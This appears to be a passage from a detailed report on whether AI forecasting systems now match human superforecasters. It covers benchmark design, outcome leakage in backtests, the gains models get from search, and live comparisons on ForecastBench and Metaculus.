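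Whether a system passes can depend on whether superforecasters or the public set the bar. In Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an update from autumn 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best AI model on the leaderboard, with a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.101 (lower is better). It did better than the public's median, which had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year, but worse than the superforecasters, who scored 0.081.

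The two groups differed in more than skill. The researchers recruited members of the public through Facebook advertisements and the survey site Prolific, and gave them an hour for 20 questions. The 39 superforecasters had nine days and could discuss their forecasts from about the halfway point. Each group's score is also for its median forecast, drawn from about 49 forecasts per question for the public and about eight for the superforecasters.

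The median of a group's forecasts is much harder to match than the forecasts of a typical member. Suppose five equally skilled people forecast five events, each with a true chance of 50%. On every event, their answers are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and each person gives each answer once across the five events. The median is always 50%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.25, the best possible for such events. Each person is off by 20 points twice and by 10 points twice, which adds (2 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.02 and gives an expected score of 0.27. The median beats all five people because, on each event, some of them guess too high and others too low.

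A system exactly as skilled as each of these people would also score 0.27. It would fall short of their median forecast by 0.02, so it would fail a test with a margin of 0.01. That shortfall would be nearly as large as the gap between the public and the superforecasters on ForecastBench.

Errors that everyone shares don't cancel. If all five people had read the same misleading report and gone five points too high, the median would be 55%, and its expected score would be 0.0025 worse than the best possible. Someone who had ignored the report and made only small errors could beat the median. So although a median usually beats most members of a group, it may not beat all of them.

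A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement raised this objection and proposed comparing one model with one person, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people. A crowd of models may gain less from averaging if the models learned from similar text and make the same mistakes. To compare one with one, examiners can simply average the individual members' scores instead of scoring the group's median forecast. In the example, the system would then have to match 0.27.

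Who is in a group also matters. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Crowd prediction systems*, found that small groups of elite forecasters were more accurate than larger, less select ones. But Karger and colleagues cite an analysis of Metaculus in which the combined forecast of all users consistently beat that of the best 5 to 30. The results may differ because the elite forecasters in the first study worked in teams, where they could share evidence and correct one another.

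Prediction markets are also hard to beat. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade on a prediction market or to state probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated forecasts. According to Penn Today, team forecasts were the most accurate once the researchers had combined them statistically. Examiners can also use a market price without recruiting anyone.

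These group benchmarks don't fit a definition of AGI as abilities about as broad as a person's, because a market or a team draws on knowledge that no single member has. Matching one would support a stronger claim, such as that a system could replace an organisation's forecasting department. A single superforecaster is a person, but an exceptional one, so that benchmark would be better as a higher grade than as the pass mark.

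The natural comparison for AGI itself is with individual adults, as Burnell and colleagues propose. This could set a very low bar, since even the tournament's well-educated volunteers struggled in a question's first week. Examiners could raise it by giving the adults brief training and search tools, and by requiring the system to beat a forecaster who knows only the base rates. They would also need to give people enough time. On ForecastBench, members of the public had about three minutes per question, hardly enough to find and read the monthly figures behind a forecast of British growth.

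## How can a test show that a system finds and uses current information?

Examiners can ask a system the same forecasting questions twice, once with access to recent information and once without. If nothing else changes, the difference between the two scores measures how well the system finds and uses that information. A single good score isn't enough, because the system may have learned the relevant facts in training, just found them or guessed well. Running the test after the event is difficult because examiners must give the system access to what people could have read before the forecast date and block everything later.

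### The same questions with and without search

FABench, the set of 287 questions dated 1 July 2026 that Wang and colleagues assembled, follows this design. Eight models answered the questions under four conditions:

- no tools
- an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before 1 July, plus 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood before that date
- live web search, with another language model withholding any page that contained later information
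- both the archive and the screened web search

Every model searched the same sources and could make up to 100 tool calls (searches and page reads) per question. The table gives scores on the Brier Index, where always forecasting 50% earns a score of 50. The last two columns are for the condition with both sources.

| Model | No tools | Archive | Screened web | Both | Gain | Pages read per question |
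|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.3 | 58.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.5 | 58.0 | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 57.5 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.8 | 57.2 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 56.2 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
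| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.9 | 51.8 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

All eight models scored higher with search, whichever sources they had, and they gained an average of 3.4 points with both. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 54.3 to 58.4, which corresponds to a fall in its Brier score from 0.209 to 0.173. The archive alone produced about four fifths of the average gain. It contains nothing from after 1 July, so leaked outcomes can't explain most of the improvement.

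Models that read more pages tended to gain more. The rank correlation between the two was 0.83, where 1 would mean that the models came in the same order on both. A model's score without tools was a poor guide to its gain (0.24). But these are only eight models, and reading more didn't guarantee a larger gain. Qwen3.8-27B read more pages than GPT-6 Sol but gained little more than half as much. To find out whether reading causes the gain, examiners would have to test one model with several reading limits.

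An earlier run suggests that such limits matter. On 232 questions dated 1 March 2026, Wang and colleagues allowed only 20 tool calls per question. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which made 33 calls per question in the July test, scored 54.1 without tools and 52.6 with the archive. Two smaller Qwen models changed by less than two points. The run also used an earlier version of the search tools, which may partly explain these results. Still, the run shows that adding search doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

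The gain also depended on the subject. With both sources, the models gained an average of 6.3 points on technology questions, where a company's own website may answer the question. They lost an average of 0.7 points on the 15 geopolitics questions, perhaps because much of what they found was commentary and rival predictions.

The gain from search would make a poor pass mark. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score without tools but one of the smaller gains. Anthropic gives its training cutoff as June 2026, two months later than that of the GPT-6 models, so it had less new information to find. A model with a much older cutoff could gain more with the same search skill. A developer could also increase the gain by submitting a system that did badly without tools. A standard should therefore set its pass mark on the score with search, and use the gain to check that current information contributed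 to that score.

### What search corrected and what it made worse

Wang and colleagues also averaged the eight models' Brier scores on each question and compared the average with 0.25, the score for answering 50%. Without tools, the average was higher, and therefore worse, than 0.25 on 117 questions. Search lowered it to 0.25 or below on 41 of these, leaving 76 above, and raised it above 0.25 on 11 of the other 170 questions. By this count, search helped almost four times as often as it hurt, but the count treats a change from 0.26 to 0.24 the same as a complete reversal.

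Wang and colleagues traced corrections to decisive evidence that was already public, such as the split vote at the Bank of Korea. In one of the three kinds of error they found, models let an unofficial report outweigh a newer official one, as they did with a launch window from social media for India's Gaganyaan test flight. The news archive didn't contain that launch window, and when models could search the archive as well as the web, only the two Qwen models still put the chance of a launch above 30%. An examiner who controls the archive could test this directly by adding one rumour and measuring how far the forecast moves.

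Models also erred by following a mistaken consensus, as in the question about the opening weekend of *Moana*. Some models found pessimistic forecasts but treated them as remote possibilities. To show whether the models were unusually credulous, a test would need a comparison group of people answering the same question.

The models also applied good evidence to the wrong case, as with the US Mint's Trump coins. With both sources, all eight models lowered their probability of a release to 35% or less. The Mint did release a Trump coin, so research made every model's forecast worse. These cases don't explain the typical failure, though, because 7 of the 11 questions on which search misled the models were about finance.

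On the 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, every model without search scored between 1.8 and 10.8 points below the market on the Brier Index. With both sources, six models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it. The environment blocked 14 prediction-market domains, so the models couldn't read the price from the market's page.

The result suggests that much of the market's advantage over a model without tools was access to recent public information. It does not show that the best models beat the market. At GPT-6 Astra's level, 2.7 points is a difference of about 0.02 in Brier score, and a test with 54 questions can reliably detect only a gap of about 0.057 or more. The 33 questions that came directly from Polymarket also had a median lifetime trading volume of only about $10,400, and a price set by so little trading may not be a demanding benchmark.

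### How outcomes leak into a test

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways leakage can happen. The system may retrieve a document published after the forecast date, or its training data may already include the outcome.

When a test asks about past events, web search can greatly raise scores by revealing the outcomes. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models 61 questions about events that had already happened. The models scored between 48 and 69 out of 100 with unrestricted web access, and between 23 and 35 when a filter removed later information. Comparing scores with and without ordinary web search would therefore largely measure whether a system can look up the result.

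The filter probably makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is. The filter, a language model given the correct answer, removes anything that states or strongly implies that answer, which can include genuine forecasts from before the event. Wang and colleagues criticise it for removing a forecast of award nominations that was published two days before they were announced. FABench's own filter is given neither the question nor the answer.

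Restricting a search engine to older pages doesn't reliably keep out newer information. Chai and colleagues give the example of a Yahoo Finance page for Apple's share price, which has an old date and a fixed address but a table that extends to the latest trading day. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a page dated January 2024 that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors. The Nobel committee announced that prize in October 2024.

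Even when every page in the search results is old, their order can also reveal later events, because the search engine's ranking reflects what has since become important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked for pages from before 2020, they got results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology.

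Even the choice of questions can reveal an answer. Suppose an examiner in 2025 uses an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the examiner can already know the answer only if it is No. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away the answer in this way. They suggest using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, which leaves fewer questions.

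FABench doesn't fully meet that condition. Some of its deadlines fall as late as 184 days after 1 July, but Wang and colleagues kept only questions that were settled by 17 September. A question about whether something will happen by the end of December can be settled by then only if the event happens or becomes impossible. To exploit this, a model would have to work out that it was taking a backtest (a test on past events) and roughly when Wang and colleagues had collected the answers. The prompt told models to answer as of 1 July, but the software that ran the GPT models also showed them the real date.

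Training data are harder to control, because a developer's stated cutoff is guidance for users, and the data may include later material. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November, for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They concede that the answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. A model's release date is a safer limit, but FABench could then have used only one of its eight models, because the other seven came out after 1 July. Wang and colleagues argue instead that the outcomes did not seem to be in any of the models' training data, since the best score without tools was only 55.0.

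A small leak could still hide in a score like that. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, assume that leaked information pulls a forecast some fraction w of the way towards the outcome. The remaining error is then (1 − w) times the honest one. Because the Brier score squares errors, the improvement is

b × [1 − (1 − w)²] = b × w(2 − w)

where b is the Brier score of the honest forecast. Suppose a system would honestly give an event a 40% chance, and the event happens. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to certainty, the system says 70% and scores 0.09, so half a leak gives three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. The benefit is largest when the honest forecast was badly wrong, so leakage helps most on surprising events.

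Researchers often look for leakage by checking whether a model does better on events from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can't separate leakage from legitimate knowledge. They tested five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, and four still did better on the older of these events. This is probably because a model knows more about the situation just after its cutoff than about the situation a year later.

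One solution is to compare the model with another whose training ended before any of the test events. Suppose the first model's Brier score rises from 0.15 before its training cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the other model's score rises from 0.19 to 0.22 over the same dates. Ageing knowledge would account for 0.03 of the first model's 0.05 increase, and the remaining 0.02 would be leakage. This works only if the two models' knowledge goes out of date at the same rate. If the comparison model is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the method overestimates leakage.

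Comparing a model's answers with and without tools gives some protection against crediting search for outcomes the model learned during training. Those outcomes raise both scores, so the gain from search shrinks. But if search results leak the outcome, the gain looks larger.

### Three defences and what they cost

| Defence | Why it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Live test | The outcome doesn't exist yet | Weeks or months of waiting, and nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions |
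| Frozen archive | Every document dates from before the forecast | The system can't find what nobody collected |
| Date-screened web search | A filter withholds later pages | The filter makes mistakes, and search results change between runs |

A live test, such as ForecastBench, gives the strongest guarantee and also deals with leakage through training. But systems tested at different times face different questions, and developers have to wait to find out whether a change to their system helped.

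An archive gives quick results that others can reproduce. FABench's archive ranks documents by their words alone, using statistics from before 1 July, which avoids the "wuhan" problem. Paleka and colleagues warn that search methods this simple may find much less. The archive is also mostly English-language news and lacks many company and government pages. On health questions, the average gain was 2.3 points with the archive and 6.2 with the screened web.

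The screening model withheld 16% of the roughly 300,000 pages it reviewed in the runs that used only web search. When Wang and colleagues had it review 3,087 pages again with more effort, it found later information in just 14 that it had let through. The second review used the same model, so it may have repeated some mistakes. Comparing scores from screened search and the archive is a better check. Screened search scored an average of only 0.9 points higher on the questions that every model answered, and part of that difference must come from useful pages missing from the archive. All the screening cost about $1,200, which is cheap enough for an official test.

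An AGI standard could combine these methods. Developers could use backtests while they build a system, and examiners could base the verdict on a live test. In the live test, people would answer at the same time as the system, with access to the same news.

### Following the news for three months

FABench asks for each forecast on a single date. People who follow a subject also have to notice when something has changed and revise their views. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replaying the news one day at a time. A system starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 questions that resolve between 1 January and 28 March. Each day it can search the articles published so far and change any of its forecasts. It learns the answers as questions resolve.

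A system has to come up with its own possible answers to each question, up to five, and give each a probability, so an accuracy of 25% is much better than it would be on a yes-or-no test. Goel and colleagues' skill score is 1 for complete confidence in the right answer, 0 for no forecast and −1 for complete confidence in a wrong answer. GPT-5.5 did best of the models they tested. Those models were available in spring 2026, so the results are a better guide to which parts of the task are difficult than to what the latest systems can do.

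| What GPT-5.5 could use | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The archive as it stood at the start, with no later news | 17.9% |
| The archive plus each day's news | 24.8% |
| Everything up to the day before the outcome, with each question asked afresh | 31.2% |

The first two rows make a cleaner comparison than FABench's. GPT-5.5 had the same search tool in both conditions, and the only difference was that one lacked the new articles, so the gain of about seven points comes from current information rather than from search in general.

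GPT-5.5 did better still when it started each question fresh, which suggests that it didn't revise its old forecasts enough in the replay. But it also worked on only one question at a time when it started fresh, while in the replay it had to handle hundreds at once. Both probably contributed to the difference of about six points.

Another experiment gives stronger evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first estimate. Goel and colleagues started five models from the forecasts of the weakest one. At the end of the three months, all five still had skill scores below zero, which means their forecasts were worse than giving none. The models had stayed below zero even though the results they received showed how poor their forecasts were. Several of them had reached positive scores when they started from their own forecasts.

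The systems kept written notes during the replay. Goel and colleagues tested three models without notes, and all three did worse, partly because they lost the lessons they had drawn from resolved questions. But models with notes sometimes treated their own earlier reasoning as established fact and became overconfident. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models made their forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the calendar, until the researchers changed the instructions to encourage updates.

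### Grading the evidence as well as the answer

A system can find good evidence and still get the answer wrong, or get it right without finding any. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades three things separately. It checks the system's answer and the probability given for it against the outcome. It also checks how many of the system's sources appear in a collection of relevant evidence that another AI system assembles after the event. Finally, it asks some systems to draw a diagram of causes and effects, and counts how many of the five most important events in a similar diagram, also drawn with hindsight, appear in their diagrams.

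WorldReasoner contains 345 questions, and the main experiment used 120 of them to test six models. Chi and colleagues left out any question that opened before a model's cutoff.

| Condition | Correct answers | Relevant sources | Key events found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 58.7% | – | – |
| Search | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
| Search and a causal diagram | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| Search and a diagram, one day before the outcome | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |

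Search again made the biggest difference to accuracy at a given date. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.4% when the models drew a diagram, but the drop could be chance, since the six models answered the same questions and their results are not independent. When the models used both search and a diagram, they found more of the key events and cited more relevant sources for the forecasts they got right than for those they got wrong. This is consistent with good evidence leading to good forecasts, but easy questions may have both clearer evidence and more obvious answers.

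Grades for evidence are rougher than grades for answers. Chi and colleagues describe their hindsight diagrams as approximate, and a match requires similar wording and a date within seven days, which partly explains why the share of key events matched is so low. Some key events may not have happened by the forecast date. Hindsight can also be unfair to a careful forecaster, because someone explaining an outcome afterwards might leave out evidence that was relevant beforehand, such as the Bank of Korea's long run of holds before it raised its rate. These grades can help examiners work out why a system failed, but they aren't reliable enough to decide whether it passes.

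### Is search the system's own ability?

All these tests count search as part of a system's abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of it and call it a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness elsewhere. They think search makes up for a model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training and, more seriously, hides the lack of a lasting memory that the model can update from experience. A system that can find a central bank's minutes with a search engine still can't use it to learn what a colleague said in a meeting last Tuesday.

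Bouchard (2025), in *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*, goes further, arguing that general intelligence requires learning quickly from very little new data. On this view, a model that looks up today's news still has frozen skills. Bouchard's main example is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind system that reached the top league of the video game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar needed the equivalent of 60,000 years of play against itself, while a human professional needs about 23 years, even on generous assumptions. Some leading players have suggested that AlphaStar's results levelled off because opponents who met it repeatedly learned how to beat it, while it couldn't learn from them.

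People look things up too. An economist who forecasts British growth checks the April figure, and nobody takes that as a sign of poor memory. Paleka and colleagues point out that human forecasters on prediction platforms can even see the crowd's current estimate before giving their own. Memory can't supply a figure published this morning. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this in practice, since they leave search on for questions about current affairs in their own test.

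The reply works for the proposed requirement, which is about gathering information and judging what it implies, but it doesn't answer the wider complaint. After a month of reading about the British economy, the economist knows the subject better and will read the next release differently, while a model that has searched for a month is unchanged except for any notes it has kept. FutureSim is better evidence on this point than *StarCraft* because it gave systems both notes and feedback. The notes helped, but the feedback wasn't enough for the systems to overcome bad starting forecasts.

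Developers could also keep training a model on the news as it arrives, which Goel and colleagues suggest as a direction for research. This might give the model something closer to the economist's growing familiarity with a subject, but the model would still need to search for anything published since its last update.

An AGI standard can test the use of current information separately from lasting learning. To test the use of current information, it can allow search and give the human comparison group the same tools. To test lasting learning, examiners could have a system follow an unfamiliar subject for a month, then take away its search tools and give it related problems that it hasn't seen. They would have to decide whether the system may keep its notes, and apply the same rule to the human group.

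## Do AI systems now forecast as well as the best people?

On the two main live tests, the best AI forecasting systems now score about the same as the best human forecasters, and neither test is precise enough to show who is ahead. ForecastBench compares today's systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. FutureEval, run by Metaculus, compares them with people answering the same questions at the same time. The top systems on both are built for forecasting and combine general-purpose models with search tools and averaging. A single general-purpose model with a simple prompt still does noticeably worse.

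Earlier claims that AI had caught up relied on backtests, which use questions that have already resolved. In a backtest on two rounds of ForecastBench questions, AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus' review of its own and others' research, treats such results as inconclusive because outcomes can leak into the information a system uses. AIA Forecaster's developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. Live tests avoid this problem because the outcomes aren't yet known.

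### Comparing today's systems with people in 2024

ForecastBench releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes by filling templates with figures from sources such as Wikipedia, Yahoo! Finance and ACLED, a database of protests and armed conflicts. Bastani and colleagues give the example of whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half are market questions, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030, and come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

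The Forecasting Research Institute publishes two main leaderboards. The Baseline board ranks models without search or other additions. The Tournament board allows any additions, and for market questions the Institute gives its own test models the market's current forecast. A system appears on the Tournament board 50 days after it enters. A preliminary board, which covers only dataset questions, usually lists it after about ten days.

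The human benchmark is the superforecasters' median forecast on 200 questions from July 2024. Karger and colleagues found that the superforecasters beat the best model at the time on these questions by more than chance could plausibly explain. The leading models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did only about as well as the public's median forecast.

Newer systems have answered different questions, so the Institute adjusts every score for difficulty. For market questions, it estimates difficulty from the market's own Brier score. For dataset questions, it uses a statistical model in which each score depends on the forecaster's skill and the question's difficulty. Because some AI models took part in several rounds, their scores can be used to compare the difficulty of old and new questions.

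Suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 in 2024 and model A scored 0.14 on the same questions. A year later, on new questions, model A scores 0.18 and a new model, B, scores 0.13. Model A's results suggest the new questions are harder by 0.04, so B would have scored about 0.09 on the old ones, slightly better than the superforecasters. But this assumes A is as good a forecaster as before. If its knowledge has gone out of date and the new questions are really only 0.02 harder, B's adjusted score should be 0.11, and the superforecasters are still ahead. Errors like this can build up when the comparison runs through several models. GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025, already had no questions in common with the superforecasters.

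### From a human lead to likely parity

In October 2025, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and projected that they would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. Most people expected it to take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

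The superforecasters still led in April 2026. On market questions they had a Brier Index of 80.3, against 75.8 for the nearest AI system, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard in March, but three fell below them as more questions resolved.

By July the gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and that several were now statistically indistinguishable from them overall. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed in the superforecasters' favour about 41% of the time (a p-value of 0.41). The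 p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these results proves equality, and the last three are somewhat stronger evidence of a human lead.

Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, although part of a score on these questions could come from copying market prices.

The Institute warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts "grows less reliable over time", that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. The best of many entrants is also likely to have been lucky as well as good, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) counted 527 forecasters on ForecastBench by 11 August. If ten equally skilled systems each had an independent random error of about one point on the Brier Index, the highest score would be about 1.5 points too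 high on average. The real effect is probably smaller because the systems answer many of the same questions, so their errors aren't independent, but Cassi's p-value doesn't account for this effect.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the standings for early autumn.

| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 |
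| Ordinary people | 62.8 |
| Ordinary language models, with no special tuning | Just over 61 |

The top two differ by about 0.0006 in Brier score, which is negligible. The bottom two rows are more surprising, since Bastani and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models given market forecasts had overtaken the public. Harford's ordinary models probably had neither market forecasts nor news, which would explain why they are behind.

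Scores from different dates are hard to compare. The superforecasters' score in October 2025 was equivalent to about 71.5 on the Index, and it has since fallen to 68.9 even though they have made no new forecasts. It probably fell because more of their long-range questions have resolved and the difficulty estimates have changed.

The Institute promised a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, which would replace much of this extrapolation with a direct comparison. It had not published any results by early December.

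### Is the human benchmark too weak?

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, charities and businesses, has made the sharpest criticism of the claim that AI systems now match the best human forecasters. The company has a commercial interest in people forecasting better than AI, but most of its objections can be checked.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, compares ForecastBench to a race that the superforecasters left two years ago. The Institute agrees that the benchmark's age is a problem. Good Judgment adds that developers now know the templates and data sources behind the dataset questions and can prepare for them, whereas the superforecasters were seeing the questions for the first time.

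It also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts. About eight of them answered each question, while even a basic Good Judgment commission uses at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. In the tournament that Tetlock and Mellers' team won, teams did better than people working alone, which supports this objection. ForecastBench therefore probably underestimates what a well-organised group of superforecasters can do.

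That matters to a company choosing between software and a team of superforecasters, but it matters less for an AGI standard, because even the median of eight superforecasters is too strict a benchmark for AGI.

Good Judgment's third objection is that too many of the questions can be answered from databases. Even some market questions can, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment's clients ask about new political situations with little data, so a high score may not carry over to their questions. But finding the right data and starting from a base rate are part of forecasting well, and superforecasters do both, so a system deserves credit for them too.

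Recent evidence suggests that superforecasters are still very good. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races as of the day before the election. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101 (lower is better), assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, where counting continued. About two fifths of that lead came from Iowa, where the superforecasters gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. This is a small test, because sixteen races on the same day share much of their uncertainty, and it didn't include an AI system.

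### The same questions at the same time

Metaculus has published two more seasons of its forecasting tests since July, and people's lead over AI systems has almost disappeared. In July, Good Judgment welcomed the tests for keeping their human benchmark up to date, and noted that Metaculus had reported human wins "by a large margin", which was true of the results available then.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how the comparison works. From January to April 2026, 173 AI forecasting programs, or bots, answered 297 questions. Ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their record and clear explanations of their reasoning, answered 99 of the same questions. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

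Metaculus combines the ten Pros' forecasts into one, usually by taking the median, and does the same for a team of ten bots. It picks the bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer. Bots that were lucky on those questions get no advantage on the questions both teams answered, so the comparison avoids the selection problem on ForecastBench.

For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

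100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well. If the Pros gave the outcome 70% and the bots gave it 57%, the score would be about −20. If the bots gave it 69%, the score would be about −1.4.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
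| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the last row follows from that p-value and the score.

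The bots did not improve steadily over the first four seasons, and the intervals are so wide that their true level could have been about −15 throughout. The jump to spring 2026 is much too large to be chance, but the further change in the summer could easily be chance (p = 0.784). The summer result is closer to zero but less certain, so if a standard allowed the bots to be up to five points worse, the spring result would pass a non-inferiority test and the summer result would not. Averaging the two seasons, weighted by their precision, puts the bots about one point behind, give or take three.

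In the spring, the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, which would happen less than 1% of the time if each side were equally likely to win each question. But their advantage was usually small, and they made some of the larger mistakes. The bots often won by more, so they nearly caught up on average.

Individual Pros have a clearer lead. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot on the shared questions. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. These rankings are noisier than the team comparison, and they are based on total points, so a bot that doesn't answer some questions falls behind. Preseen-Chestnut, for example, answered only 71 questions in spring and came 15th, although its average score was higher than those of six Pros.

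The Pros could also see and discuss one another's forecasts, so their individual scores partly reflect the group's work. Some probably used AI as well. *AI Forecasting in 2026* says that human forecasters, including Pros, use language models, and cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy by 24 to 28%. A new human benchmark may therefore measure people with AI help. ForecastBench's old benchmark has less of this problem, because any AI help available to superforecasters in July 2024 was much weaker.

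### An open tournament

The Metaculus Cup is an open competition in which bots can take part but cannot win prizes. In the spring 2026 Cup, a system from the forecasting company Preseen came third, as de Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

Bots did even better in the summer. De Neufville reports that on 20 August, before the Cup had ended, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points. Two people followed, with 621 and 588. Bots from Cassi and another company, Mantic, were fourth and fifth, and bots held five of the top ten places. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, so it has no final result yet.

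De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now thinks the two are close, mainly because a system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. But he compares these tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI systems are as good as people.

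A high rank in the Cup can also be misleading because many people answer only a few questions. In spring 2026, one of Metaculus' own bots, a Claude Sonnet 4.5 model with search and a simple prompt, ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. Only 54 forecasters answered more than three quarters of the questions, and 33rd place in a group that size is below the middle.

### Which systems earned these scores?

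| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary models on ForecastBench | Just over 61, against 68.9 for superforecasters |
| One model with news search and a simple prompt (GPT-5.1) | 18th of 173 bots in FutureEval, spring 2026 |
| Cassi's specialised pipeline | Statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, July 2026 |
| Best single bot in FutureEval, spring 2026 | 4.51 points behind the Pro team |
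| Team of ten top bots in FutureEval, summer 2026 | 0.26 points behind the Pro team |

Cassi's pipeline breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries for them, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, runs several kinds of news and web search in parallel, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle the question, and averages several runs.

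Such systems don't necessarily take a large organisation to build, since hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in the spring. Adding more bots to a team doesn't necessarily improve it. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than a team of the ten best.

Metaculus runs its own bots with a simple set-up to compare the underlying models. In spring 2026 it ran 65, all with the same prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt has the model consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and a scenario that would lead to each answer. Most of the bots also search the news and submit a combination of five forecasts, so they are not bare models.

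The best of these simple bots came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus concludes that bot makers have become better at building systems around models. Newer models probably helped too. Of the ten best-placed outside bots whose makers answered a survey, nine used GPT-5.4, while Metaculus' best simple bot used GPT-5.1. Outside developers could also update their bots during the season, but Metaculus kept its own unchanged.

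### How far do general models trail?

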